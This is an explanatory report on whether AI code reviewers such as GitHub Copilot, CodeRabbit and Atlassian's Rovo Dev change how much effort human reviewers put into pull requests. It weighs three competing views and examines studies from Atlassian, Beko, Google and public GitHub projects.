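# Human reviewer effort when AI reviewers also comment on pull requests

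## What a pull request review is and what an AI reviewer adds

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is merged. On GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, this happens on a pull request, a page introduced in 2008 that shows a proposed change and lets other people comment on it, approve it or ask for something different. Since 2023 many teams have added an AI reviewer, a tool built on a large language model that posts comments, often before any colleague has opened the change. The colleague may then read the change as closely as before, read it less closely, or spend extra time sorting through the tool's comments. Researchers and tool vendors have tried to find out which happens, mostly from records of what reviewers write and when, but it is much harder to determine how closely anyone read the code.

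### From opening to merge

Suppose a program fetches data from another company's server, which sometimes refuses because it has received too many requests. A developer, the author of the change, adds a dozen lines that make the program try again. She saves them on a branch, a separate line of work on the codebase, and opens a pull request to bring the branch into the main version. The pull request page shows a short description of what the change is for and, below it, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, called the diff. Automated tests start to run.

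A colleague opens the page as the human reviewer. He leaves an inline comment next to the line that starts the loop, saying that the program will keep retrying forever if the server refuses a request without giving a waiting time. He then submits his review as "Request changes", which means the author should fix something first. GitHub's other two options are "Comment", which leaves remarks without a ruling, and "Approve", which signals that the change can go in. The author limits the number of attempts and pushes the new version to the same pull request, and the reviewer looks again and approves. An approval is silent if the reviewer writes nothing with it, and a review is substantive if it includes at least one comment in the reviewer's own words. Someone with the right permission, often the author herself, then presses the merge button. Many repositories (codebases stored with their history)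 have a rule that blocks the merge until one or more reviewers have approved.

Reviews have purposes beyond catching bugs like the endless loop. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. People gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but fewer of the comments were about defects than that answer would suggest. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions. In the example, the reviewer now knows that the program retries and can repair it when the author is on holiday. He could also have asked whether the retry belongs in this part of the program, which is a design question rather than a bug. GitHub's *Code review in the age of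 AI* lists such trade-offs among the tasks that stay with people, along with mentoring junior engineers and deciding whether a feature should exist. Reviews also provide accountability, because an approval puts a second name on the record next to the author's.

### How an AI reviewer works

Automated comments on pull requests are older than language models. Rule-based bots apply fixed checks, such as for an outdated software component or a badly formatted line, and give the same output whenever the same condition holds. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) contrasts these bots with GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, which uses learned heuristics to approximate human judgement and can therefore comment on faults that nobody wrote a rule for.

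On GitHub, a person can request a review from Copilot through the same menu that lists colleagues, or an administrator can have it automatically review every pull request and every later push. Authors can also get an AI review before a colleague looks at the change. According to GitHub, they can run one in their editor on changes they have not yet saved to the project's history, and in June GitHub (2026) made it easier to request one on a draft pull request. In *The executive's guide* (Bauer, 2025), one developer says he requests Copilot's review if no colleague has already requested it, works on something else, and comes back to read its comments. A person who reviews the change after that may find the simplest mistakes already fixed and see no sign that they existed.

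The tool next gathers context, since the changed lines alone are seldom enough to understand a change. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, does this. It copies the repository and maps which parts of the code depend on which. It runs more than 25 linters (programs that check code against fixed rules) and security scanners. It also adds related entries from the project's issue tracker and lessons stored from developers' earlier feedback, and it can search the web for documentation. A reviewer that searches the codebase and runs tools like this is called "agentic", whereas many earlier systems received only the changed fragment. Copilot also uses the wider repository and files that set out a team's standards. In November, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced a preview in which Copilot can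 also use related public repositories.

The next steps are drafting and filtering comments. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Copilot now gives the same change to several AI reviewers that work independently, because separate runs catch different bugs. On a benchmark of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup, at the same budget of $3 per review. More reviewers also produce more false alarms, so the system filters their findings. In the cheapest tier, Lite, it groups reports of the same issue and posts a comment only when enough reviewers have flagged it, so it can drop a real bug that only one reviewer found. The two more expensive tiers use another model to check the findings, and that model can open files outside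 the change. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but another file showed that the app already handled the case, which gave the system a reason to drop the warning.

| Tier | AI reviewers | Filter | Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | about 4 minutes | $0.19 |
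| Balanced (default) | 3 | Further model checks findings | 61% | about 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | 8, across three models | Further model checks and combines findings | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

The figures come from GitHub's own tests, as reported by Pogorelec. GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, but Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. The figures still give a sense of what remains for a person to do. GitHub estimates that the most thorough tier misses about a third of the issues. Balanced had the most accurate comments, with 75% pointing to a real issue, so on any tier someone has to read and dismiss at least one comment in four.

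Last, the tool posts its comments. Copilot places each comment on the lines it concerns, labels it high, medium or low severity, and often includes a fix that the author can apply in a couple of clicks. GitHub's example of a useful comment points out the same fault as the example above, a retry loop with no limit. People can reply to a Copilot comment, but GitHub notes that the replies are visible only to other people, not to Copilot, and that a repeat review may raise points that someone has already resolved. Developers accepted 36.4% of the CodeRabbit comments that Lin and colleagues studied, a sample that included only comments that had received a reply.

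The number of comments AI reviewers leave has also changed. In early 2026 Copilot averaged about 5.1 comments per review and posted nothing in 29% of reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In the later tests of the three tiers, Lite and Balanced left just over one finding per review and Max left about two. GitHub may have counted different things each time, but a human reviewer at the end of 2026 probably sees fewer AI comments than the reviewers in studies from 2025 did.

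### Arrival and use

CodeRabbit came out on 19 September 2023. Copilot code review entered public preview on 26 February 2025, and Xu and colleagues treat that launch as a natural experiment. It became generally available on 4 April 2025, when GitHub reported that more than one million developers had tried it (*Copilot code review now generally available*, 2025).

Lin and colleagues report that by March 2026 CodeRabbit had more than 200,000 installations and was the most installed code review app in GitHub's marketplace. GitHub's latest published count, from early 2026, was 60 million Copilot reviews. Copilot then accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Because one pull request can receive several reviews, Copilot's share of reviews does not show review coverage, the share of pull requests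 that receive at least one review of a given kind. Nor does it show how many of the changes reviewed by Copilot were also examined by a person. Pull request authorship was also changing. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that by October 2026 AI agents started 40% of pull requests on GitHub.

### Who approves, and who answers for the merge

Until recently, AI reviews on GitHub were only advisory. According to GitHub's documentation from August 2025, Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which did not count towards a repository's required approvals. This changed on 1 September 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment does not affect whether the change can be merged, but administrators can turn on a setting that lets Copilot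 submit an approval that counts the same as a colleague's. The setting is off by default and still in public preview. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

A Copilot review does not count as a required approval by default, but an administrator can choose to let it count. If a repository then requires one approval and Copilot gives it, the author can merge a change that no second person has opened. GitHub is stricter when someone asks Copilot to create the pull request. That person may approve it, but GitHub does not count their approval, so someone else has to approve it.

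In *Code review in the age of AI* (2025), GitHub holds that the developer who presses "Merge" is accountable for the code that ships, even when a model wrote part of it. This is a company's statement of principle about its own product, and it does not specify how thoroughly a human reviewer should check a change that a tool has already passed.

Psychologists have named two ways that reviewer's effort might slip. Social loafing is working less hard in a group than one would alone, as when a reviewer skims a pull request because the AI reviewer has "done" it. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid so much that one misses what it misses or accepts what it gets wrong, as when a reviewer reads carefully but only where the tool left comments. The engineering teams Bauer spoke to described people taking an AI review with few comments as proof that the whole change is sound, which is close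 to automation bias. Their accounts show that practitioners recognise the problem, but not how often it occurs.

### What researchers can count

In this report, review effort means the attention a human reviewer gives to a change. Logs don't record attention, so researchers infer it from comments, time, or the defects reviewers find. Each of these can change while attention stays the same.

Comment counts are the easiest measure of reviewer effort to collect, but they track it imperfectly. A reviewer may study a good change for half an hour and approve it without comment, or glance at another and leave four remarks on variable names. An AI reviewer complicates the count further because people have little reason to repeat its comments. Fixing mistakes before opening a pull request also reduces the number of human comments. Developers interviewed by GitHub said that running a Copilot review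 at that stage cut the back-and-forth by roughly a third, but that drop can come entirely from trivial mistakes that never reached the reviewer.

Cycle time, the time a change takes to be merged or closed, is a weak measure of reviewer effort because in many teams it consists largely of waiting. A change that waits two days for a five-minute review has a long cycle time, even though nobody spent long reviewing it. Studies also start measuring at different points: when the author opens the pull request, when the author requests a review, or when the first response arrives.

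The number of defects found is the measure closest to the purpose of review, but the raw count also misleads. Suppose a change contains ten faults and a human reviewer working alone finds five. If an AI reviewer comments first and the author fixes six faults, the human might then find two of the remaining four. The human's count falls from five to two, even though they still find half of the faults present. Calculating that share requires knowing how many faults the change contained at the start, which nobody knows in real projects. Escaped defects, the faults that pass review and get merged, may surface months later or never.

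How well any of these measures can support a causal claim depends on the study's design. A before-and-after comparison shows that comments or times changed once a team adopted a tool, but anything else that changed in those months could be the cause. Comparing AI-reviewed changes with other changes is no more reliable. GitHub's *Copilot-reviewed pull request merge metrics now in the usage metrics API* (2026) suggests comparing the merge time of Copilot-reviewed pull requests with the overall median, but teams may send the tool their simplest changes, or their riskiest. A difference-in-differences study adds a group that did not adopt the tool. If comments per pull request fall from 4 to 3 among adopters and from 4 to 3.5 among the others, the estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or half a comment fewer. The estimate holds only if both groups would otherwise have followed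 the same trend, an assumption that fails when the adopters also began using AI agents to write their code. In a randomised trial, chance decides which teams or pull requests get the AI reviewer, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the tool, at least in that company and for the outcome measured. However, a reviewer who handles pull requests both with and without the AI reviewer may carry habits from one kind to the other. Laboratory experiments can measure missed defects more accurately, because the researchers plant the defects and know which ones each participant missed. They can also record how long people look at each line. But participants usually read unfamiliar code for an hour or so, know they are being watched, and will never have to maintain what they approve.

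## Three views of what AI review does to human effort

People who build, use and study AI reviewers disagree about how these tools usually affect human effort. Some argue that they relieve human reviewers of routine work, others that they lead people to check less, and others that they add work. Any of these effects could be present when a colleague approves a change without comment ten minutes after an AI reviewer has posted on it. The colleague may have spent the time on the design because the AI had dealt with the routine faults, glanced at the code and approved it because it had already been reviewed, or spent the time working out whether the AI's comments were right.

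### Relief: the AI takes the routine faults

The argument that AI review reduces human effort starts with what reviewers commented on before AI reviewers existed. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite Beller and colleagues, who sorted more than 1,400 changes that developers made in response to reviews in two open-source projects. Three quarters of the changes concerned maintainability, such as naming and readability, and a quarter concerned what the code does. A reviewer can often spot a bad name from the diff alone, but finding a functional fault usually requires understanding the whole change. If a tool handled the comments that need only the diff, people could write far fewer comments and still contribute most of what a tool cannot.

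GitHub argues this for Copilot, to which it assigns what it calls the "grind" layer of review: typos, unused arguments, inconsistent variable names, and code that resembles a known security hole. Atlassian argues the same for Rovo Dev Code Reviewer, the AI reviewer on its code-hosting service, Bitbucket. The tool first checks the repetitive parts that need little context, engineers then focus on logic and architecture, and a person decides whether to accept each suggestion. Greg Foster of Graphite, another company with a code review product, divides the work similarly in *Why AI will never replace human code review* (2025). He assigns objective checks to the AI and leaves people the judgements that depend on business context, architecture and mentoring.

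All three companies gain when teams adopt AI review, so they have a commercial reason not to say that it makes engineers careless. They know what their tools check, but that doesn't show what people do with the time saved. Atlassian, for instance, treats a 35.6% fall in human-written comments in its own repositories as a lighter workload, though comments would also fall if engineers had stopped reading closely.

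GitHub answered that objection in its post on 60 million reviews, writing that faster merges should come from "confident fixes, not less scrutiny". To that end, it tracks developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to Copilot's comments and whether pull request authors resolve the flagged issues before merging. Both signals concern only the comments Copilot made, so they can't show whether a colleague read the lines it didn't comment on.

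The vendors also accept that reducing reviewers' work depends on withholding AI comments that add little. Atlassian uses a second model to check each draft comment and remove those that are factually wrong about the change. A smaller model, trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments, then keeps the ones likely to lead to an edit. GitHub says that "silence is better than noise" and also filters Copilot's findings.

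Some reviewers with no product to sell also describe relief. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most with heavy review loads. One said that getting lower-level review "out of the way" allows a much richer review of the larger questions. Interviewees who trusted the AI to clear up many of the defects said they could concentrate on those questions with less worry.

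Brian Houck, who researches developer productivity, thinks time saved on naming disputes moves to design only if someone decides which changes need a person and sets aside time to read them. Many teams already argued over small points while serious ones went unexamined, and in *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) expects AI to amplify such habits. His example is RADAR, a system at Meta that automates the review of selected changes of low to medium risk and sends riskier ones to people. This gives people fewer changes to read, rather than fewer faults to find in each. Meta's team acknowledges that people may learn less about code that no colleague reviews.

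Continuous integration, which builds and tests every change automatically, is a precedent from older automation. Cassee and colleagues found less discussion on pull requests after projects adopted it. Kamalı and colleagues cite this finding and take it as a sign that the automation had freed reviewers for other concerns. The parallel with AI review is loose, though, because a passing build shows only that the tests that ran succeeded, while an AI review covers the whole change in prose and looks much like a colleague's.

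### Reduced checking: a reviewed change looks checked

That resemblance worries people who expect AI review to make colleagues check less. In *AI Code Review*, Boyko imagines a developer who opens a pull request and thirty seconds later reads "Looks good to me. No issues found," which feels like an approval. A week later, the same code causes a subtle authorisation bug in production. The message meant only that the tool had found nothing to report, but a colleague would use the same words after reading the change.

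A developer on DEV Community tells a true story of this kind in *AI Is Quietly Destroying Code Review*. One AI tool had helped write a change and another had reviewed it, and the developer, who had five years' experience, approved it with "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Three weeks later, the change caused a data inconsistency that took 40 hours to debug. When the developer read the code properly, the problem was plainly visible among the tidy formatting and well-chosen names. The story illustrates the mechanism well, but it can't show that AI review caused the lapse, since the developer might have skimmed the change without it.

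Even diligent reviewers may put less effort into changes that an AI reviewer has passed. Suppose one change in ten contains a serious fault, and the AI catches two thirds of those and never raises a false alarm. Of 300 changes, 30 are faulty and the AI flags 20, so 10 faulty changes remain among the 280 it passes. A colleague who reads those 280 carefully will find a serious fault in one of every 28, compared with one in ten without AI review. A busy person will notice that reading these changes is less rewarding, even though only a human reader could still catch the 10 remaining faults.

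The argument also concerns responsibility. When an author, an AI and a colleague have all handled a change, each person can assume that the other or the AI read it carefully. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), which reports how developers expect code review to change, points out that a team may hand part of the evaluation to tools that cannot bear responsibility for it. The human reviewer remains formally accountable, but it becomes less clear whose judgement determined the outcome.

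One could instead argue that because an AI cannot take the blame, the people involved should be more careful, since they have nobody to share it with. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) gives this some support. Engineers described accountability in reviews between colleagues as a shared norm, like a social contract. When a language model reviewed their code, they spoke instead of a personal duty to verify its feedback and decide what to adopt. But these engineers were mostly receiving feedback on their own work. A colleague who reviews the code after the AI has a weaker stake in it, and may find it easier to relax a personal standard that no one is checking than an obligation to a teammate.

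Pressure from colleagues makes it easier still. "People are in a rush," one developer told Newman and colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Others at the company avoided agentic review because they feared losing their understanding of the code. Even GitHub's own guide treats the danger as serious. Bauer reports that some teams deliberately maintain a "healthy skepticism toward AI reviews" and spell out what such reviews can realistically detect.

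### A causal theory built from 3,100 documents

Posts and interviews like these are easy to find on any side of the question. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected many of them and used them to build a causal theory.

They did so because their own counts could be read in two opposite ways, and more data of the same kind would not have shown which was right. They had used records from 2,860 public GitHub repositories to see who took part in reviewing pull requests written by AI agents. In the average project, the developer who had started the agent was the only person in the review thread for 40.1% of these pull requests. For human-written pull requests, the author was the only person in 21.5%. The difference could mean more independent review, if the agent is the author and the developer is a separate reviewer, or less, if the agent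 is a tool and the developer has reviewed their own work.

So the researchers examined what practitioners say about causes. They gathered 38,709 documents, about four fifths of them Reddit threads and the rest web articles. To avoid biasing the collection, they paired each web search with one for the opposite opinion. They dropped documents that were not really about code review, kept those from 2025 and 2026, and drew a random sample of 3,100. Language models then labelled passages in the sample and attached a verbatim quotation to every label. Three versions of the labelling model worked in parallel. One was neutral, one was told to look for ways AI erodes review, and one was told to look for ways AI strengthens it.

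This produced 4,838 labels. The researchers built the theory from them largely by hand, using models to sort labels and find quotations. They also tried having a model extract the causal claims directly, but it returned 15,029 statements, many shallow or redundant. The finished theory has 26 constructs, such as review load and code quality, and 67 relationships between them.

Much of it runs through "review depth", the attention a reviewer applies to a change. Several things lower it:

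- Automated review does, and as people read less of each other's code they lose shared ownership, knowledge of the codebase and practice at reviewing.
- A heavier review load does, because people skim to keep up and because fatigue makes them care less.
- Polished AI-written code does, because readers take neatness for correctness. Scepticism towards AI output works the other way and makes them read harder.

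Under the theory, AI can also ease a reviewer's work, for example by clearing routine points first. This in effect makes the reviewer more skilled, so the same reading time catches more faults. But reviewers who concentrate on intent and architecture build up "comprehension debt", meaning that the team owns code its members do not understand in detail. Agarwal and colleagues expect this even when reviewers pay close attention. If they are right, the division of labour that GitHub and Atlassian recommend could work as intended and still leave a team less able to repair its own software.

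The theory leaves some points contested, including whether fully automated review improves code quality and security. It predicts that team policies that require a careful pass, or forbid "the AI did it" as an excuse, should make reviews deeper and slower.

Agarwal and colleagues call the theory proposed, not validated. Their sources over-represent enthusiastic early adopters, include vendor advocacy, and may include text written by a language model. The researchers inferred some relationships from passages where no practitioner stated the link outright. Support for the most relevant link, from automated review to lower attention, looks thin. The practitioner quoted there complains that AI reviewers rarely pass on knowledge, not that people pay less attention. The evidence for the effect of a heavy load is much more direct. Several people describe reviewers who skim or rubber-stamp because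 there is too much to read.

### Added work: someone has to review the AI's review

An AI reviewer can produce a warning in seconds, but a person then has to find out whether it is true. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' collection describes models that confidently report a critical SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database, in a query that is safe. To dismiss that warning, someone has to look at how the query handles outside input. A careful person will check every time, because ignoring a correct warning could be a disaster. Respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* said they would need to "review the AI review".

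The developers who spoke to Newman and colleagues described several ways AI review can add work. One said that agents comment on entire files, which makes the pull request impossible to review. Another had seen people introduce new problems by changing code in response to AI comments that sounded plausible but made no sense. A developer who had let an agent post automatically found that it "went nuts". After colleagues complained, he began running it privately and sifting the results himself. Another declined to run AI reviews on colleagues' changes because requesting one meant taking responsibility for verifying all its output.

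Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, reports that some developers dismiss AI comments as "text noise". Ignoring every comment saves time, but it also means missing valid warnings. Osmani advises teams to switch off the unhelpful types of comment and treat the rest like a spellchecker's suggestions.

Whether an AI reviewer saves time depends on how many comments a person has to check and how many of the good ones that person would have written anyway. Suppose an AI reviewer posts four comments that take three minutes each to verify, or twelve minutes in all. Three are correct. The human reviewer would have raised only one of these, taking five minutes to find it and write it up. The review takes seven minutes longer but catches two more faults, which may justify the extra time.

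It also matters who spends the twelve minutes. If the author deals with the AI's comments before asking for a review, the colleague may never have to read them. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees wanted a clear signal that a change has finished its rounds of AI review and is ready for human reviewers. Supporters of the relief view would agree, and on this point the two camps differ mainly over how often authors deal with the comments first.

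Another interviewee said that people increasingly push out whatever the agent produced and expect others to be "the checks and balances". This leads to the claim that easier review invites more submissions. An author who expects a quick AI review, followed by a colleague's, has less reason to polish a change or to ask whether anyone needs it, so more changes arrive and each is less finished. As an example of where this can lead, Osmani describes how the maintainers of OCaml, a programming language, turned down a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request because nobody had the capacity to review it.

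The reasoning is plausible, but it is the least documented part of the case. People who complain about the number of changes to review mostly blame AI that writes code, as Houck and Osmani do, and the OCaml pull request would have been just as long without AI reviewers. Causation may even run the other way. One interviewee built a review agent because he could have spent eight hours a day on reviews alone. If a team adopts an AI reviewer because it already has too many changes to review, it will look afterwards as if the AI reviewer caused the increase.

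### An omitted comment and an omitted check

All three views have to account for the comments that people do not write, which can mean very different things. Suppose the earlier change, in which a program retries a refused request with no limit, has a second fault. When the program finally gives up, it returns an empty result instead of an error, so the rest of the software runs as though there were no data. The AI reviewer flags the endless retries but misses the empty result.

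One colleague reads the whole change, notices the endless retries, and writes nothing about them because the AI has already pointed them out. This is an omitted comment; the colleague still checked the code and has a fair chance of noticing the empty result too. Another colleague sees that the AI has commented and the author has responded, and approves without opening the diff. This is an omitted check, and the empty result will certainly get through. If the first colleague also misses the empty result, GitHub's records of the two reviews may look identical.

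Some cases lie in between. A colleague might read only the lines next to the AI's comment, checking the retries but skipping everything else. Another might read the whole change, notice a clumsy variable name and decide not to mention it. Developers told Newman and colleagues that they had become choosier about which issues to raise as the volume of changes grew. That would lower their comment counts with or without an AI reviewer, even if they read as carefully as before.

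Studies usually sort reviews by whether the reviewer wrote something. For example, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) separates substantive reviews from silent approvals. This distinction is clear and easy to apply to thousands of pull requests, but it doesn't measure reading, which is what the argument is about. It counts both the first colleague's thorough reading and the second colleague's skipped check as silent approvals.

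Reviewers often left no comments even before Copilot reviewed any code. In 2024 Gon and colleagues, cited by Kamalı and colleagues, reported that reviewers had left no comment on 64.7% of pull requests in five large projects. These comment-free reviews were 3.5 times as likely as commented ones to show signs of a hasty "looks good to me". A lack of comments is therefore linked to less care on average, but it can't identify which approvals were careless. Voss adds that the merge history records careful and careless approvals identically. Pull request authors also pushed more new commits after comment-free approvals, so some of the merged code had never been approved.

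The review record alone does not show whether a reviewer who left no comment had checked the code. To investigate this, researchers can measure how long people look at lines the AI did not comment on, or plant faults that the AI is known to miss and count how many the human reviewers find.

### What each view predicts

The total number of escaped defects can fall even when human reviewers stop checking. In the earlier example of a change with ten faults, a person working alone misses five. If the AI's comments lead the author to fix six, four remain. A colleague who still finds half of those lets two escape, while a colleague who finds none lets all four escape, which is still fewer than five. A team that watches only this total could therefore mistake reduced checking for relief. A better measure is the share of the AI's misses that the human catches, which is half for the first colleague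 and zero for the second.

Added work can also lead to reduced checking. A reviewer with spare time can verify every AI comment and still read the code, but Agarwal and colleagues' theory predicts that attention will fall once the queue outgrows the hours available. The table therefore gives two predictions for the added-work view where queue size matters. To tell an overloaded reviewer from one who trusts the AI too much, a study has to compare people who have similar numbers of changes to read.

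| Measure | Relief | Reduced checking | Added work | Where views agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per pull request | Fewer, mainly routine ones | Fewer of every kind | As many or more, including replies to the AI | **Relief and reduced checking:** fewer |
| Time from opening to human approval | Shorter | Shorter | Longer | **Relief and reduced checking:** shorter |
| Human reading time per pull request | About the same, with more spent on design | Shorter, especially where the AI was silent | Longer; shorter if reviewers are overloaded | **Reduced checking and overload:** shorter |
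| Escaped defects in total | Fewer | Fewer or more, depending on how much the AI catches | Fewer; possibly more if reviewers are overloaded | **All three** allow fewer |
| Share of the AI's misses that the human catches | Same or higher | Lower | About the same; lower if reviewers are overloaded | **Reduced checking and overload:** lower |

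## Whether human reviewers write fewer comments

Of the three views, only the added-work view predicts that the number of human comments will hold steady or rise. The results so far are mixed. Atlassian found fewer human comments on pull requests that its AI reviewer had commented on, the appliance maker Beko found almost no overall change, and a study of public GitHub projects found more comments after maintainers adopted Copilot. The evidence for a fall is somewhat better than the evidence for a rise, but neither is strong. The two groups of pull requests that Atlassian compared may differ in other ways, and the GitHub count may include comments that Copilot wrote.

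### Discussion after rule-based bots

Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021) had earlier asked the same question about rule-based bots in *Quality Gatekeepers*. They studied 1,194 open-source projects on GitHub, nearly all of which had adopted either Codecov or Coveralls. These bots report test coverage, the share of a project's code that its automated tests run. When someone opens a pull request, the bot comments on whether the change raises or lowers that share.

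For each project, the researchers studied the year before the bot's first comment and the year after, leaving out the 30 days around that date. They calculated the median number of comments per pull request each month, excluding the bot's. Then they used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend to the months before adoption and another to the months after, and tests for a jump or a change in slope between them. Ordinary changes in a project, such as a growing community, should continue smoothly through the adoption date, so a sudden break suggests that the bot had an effect. The study had no comparison group of projects without bots.

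At adoption, the number of merged pull requests rose by about 10% and the number closed without merging fell by about 15%. Comments changed far less. On merged pull requests, they rose by about 2% at first, then fell by about 0.2% a month relative to the earlier trend. Wessel and colleagues describe this as reduced communication, but the decline takes roughly a year to cancel the initial rise, so by the end of the study these projects had about as many comments per merged pull request as the earlier trend predicted. On pull requests closed without merging, comments fell by about 2.5% at adoption, with no further change in trend.

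The researchers also interviewed 12 open-source developers. Eight said that the bot's feedback had changed what people discussed. One remembered a maintainer who kept having to write that tests were missing, until the bot did it for her. Another suspected that developers had become "a bit overdependent on bots" and trusted them too much. Developers were therefore already suggesting, years before Copilot reviewed any code, both that bots saved reviewers work and that people checked less because of them. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, partly because the researchers told each developer that communication had fallen and then asked why.

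The average also hides differences between projects. Before the main study, Wessel and colleagues examined two projects that used Codecov. Human comments rose after adoption in CakePHP, a web framework, but didn't clearly change in the project behind the Julia programming language.

A coverage bot can replace only comments about missing tests. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes an early test of a Google AI reviewer, AutoCommenter, which uses a language model to point out where code departs from the company's written best practices. In July 2023, Google switched it on for about half of its developers, chosen at random. Google found no statistically significant change (one too large to be easily explained by chance) in how many rounds of comments and responses authors and reviewers exchanged, or in how much time developers actively spent on a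 review.

The random assignment and the measure of active reviewing time are strengths, but AutoCommenter did much less than a current AI reviewer. Google's tests before the experiment suggested it would comment on about 4% of changed files, and only about best practices. Google also kept its absolute figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how small a change the experiment could have detected. The result shows that an AI reviewer that rarely comments doesn't necessarily change how people review, but the experiment didn't test one that comments more often.

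### The fall at Atlassian

In *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) report on a year of using Atlassian's AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, in more than 1,900 of the company's own repositories, where it posted over 54,000 comments. They credit the tool with 35.6% fewer human-written comments per pull request and a 30.8% shorter cycle time, measured from opening to merge or to the end of the build that follows.

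The pull requests behind these figures all came from repositories where Rovo Dev was switched on, so the figures do not compare teams that had the tool with teams that did not. The researchers took pull requests from January to July 2025, leaving out the busiest repositories, and divided them by whether Rovo Dev had commented. The 43,633 with at least one Rovo Dev comment had an average of 2.87 human comments and a median cycle time of 14.35 hours. The 42,981 without one had an average of 4.45 human comments and a median cycle time of 20.73 hours.

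The study compares pull requests that received Rovo Dev comments with those that did not, rather than adopters with non-adopters, and the two sets may not be comparable. Rovo Dev runs when someone opens a pull request, and it posts nothing if no comment survives its filters. Suppose it comments often on small, self-contained changes but rarely on redesigns that colleagues argue over for days. The redesigns would then have more human comments and longer cycle times even if nobody read Rovo Dev's comments. The bias could also run the other way. Two-line fixes may draw no comments from either the tool or colleagues, which would lower the average for pull requests without AI comments and hide part of a real fall. The study doesn't adjust for the size of the change, its purpose or its author, so the 35.6% fall in human comments could be an overestimate or an underestimate.

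In the same study, Rovo Dev left an average of 2.1 comments per pull request, and in the last week studied, developers changed the code in response to 38.7% of its comments. That makes about 0.8 fixes per pull request. If each fix saved a colleague exactly one comment, the fixes would explain half of the gap of about 1.6 human comments per pull request. The researchers do not say whether they counted only reviewers' comments. If they also counted replies from pull request authors, the fixes could explain more of the gap, because each could also have saved the author's reply and the reviewer's answer.

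The second result suggests that each fix prevented less than one human comment. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also ran Rovo Dev on 1,468 past pull requests and compared its comments with those of the human reviewers. It matched a human comment in both place and meaning on only 7% of these pull requests. If people and the tool mostly notice different things, the tool's comments can't directly replace many human ones. Most of the gap would then come from differences between the pull requests, or from people commenting less on issues the tool had not raised. They might do so because they check less, or because they hold back minor remarks when a page already has several comments.

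To account for differences between pull requests, the researchers added a before-and-after analysis. They tracked the weekly average of human comments across the repositories for 52 weeks before Rovo Dev became widely available and 24 weeks after. The average fell, and the drop was statistically significant (p = 0.013). This is better evidence of a fall because it covers all the pull requests, whether or not Rovo Dev commented on them, but the analysis still has no comparison group.

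*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source repositories for AI research and development, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell by roughly half from their level in early 2024, including on pull requests with no detectable sign of AI-written code. Part of the decline could come from longer changes, since the measure divides comments by lines. Even so, a company that adopted an AI reviewer during this period might have recorded fewer human comments even if it hadn't adopted one.

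### Three projects at Beko

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied an earlier generation of tools at the software division of Beko, a home appliance maker. From November 2023, the division introduced a bot that commented on every pull request, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and an open-source program now called Qodo PR-Agent. The researchers analysed 4,335 pull requests from the three projects that had used the bot longest, 1,568 of them from after the bot was introduced.

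| Project | Human comments per pull request, before and after | Average time from opening to closure, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1: sales portal for businesses | 0.14 → 0.29 | 2h 48m → 4h 38m |
| 2: enterprise management platform | 0.37 → 0.08 | 6h 6m → 3h 7m |
| 3: hub for AI products | 0.50 → 0.49 | 20h 22m → 30h 51m |
| All three | 0.31 → 0.28 | 5h 52m → 8h 20m |

In Project 1, human comments doubled and pull requests stayed open longer. In Project 2, human comments fell by more than three quarters and pull requests closed in about half the time. In Project 3, human comments hardly changed, while closure slowed by half. All of these changes were statistically significant except the one in Project 3's comments, and the small overall fall in comments from 0.31 to 0.28 was not significant either.

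The overall row can mislead because the three projects' shares of the pull requests changed after the bot was introduced. If the row is a simple average over all pull requests, the project figures imply that Project 2 supplied about two thirds of them before the bot and only about a fifth afterwards, while Project 1's share grew from under a third to about two thirds. Had the earlier mix persisted, average human comments would have fallen from 0.31 to about 0.16, and pull requests would have closed slightly faster, in about five hours. With the later mix throughout, comments would have risen from about 0.24 to 0.28, and closure would have slowed from about six hours to more than eight. The well-known slowdown from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes therefore depends heavily on which project was busier in each period, so the three separate results are better evidence of the bot's effect.

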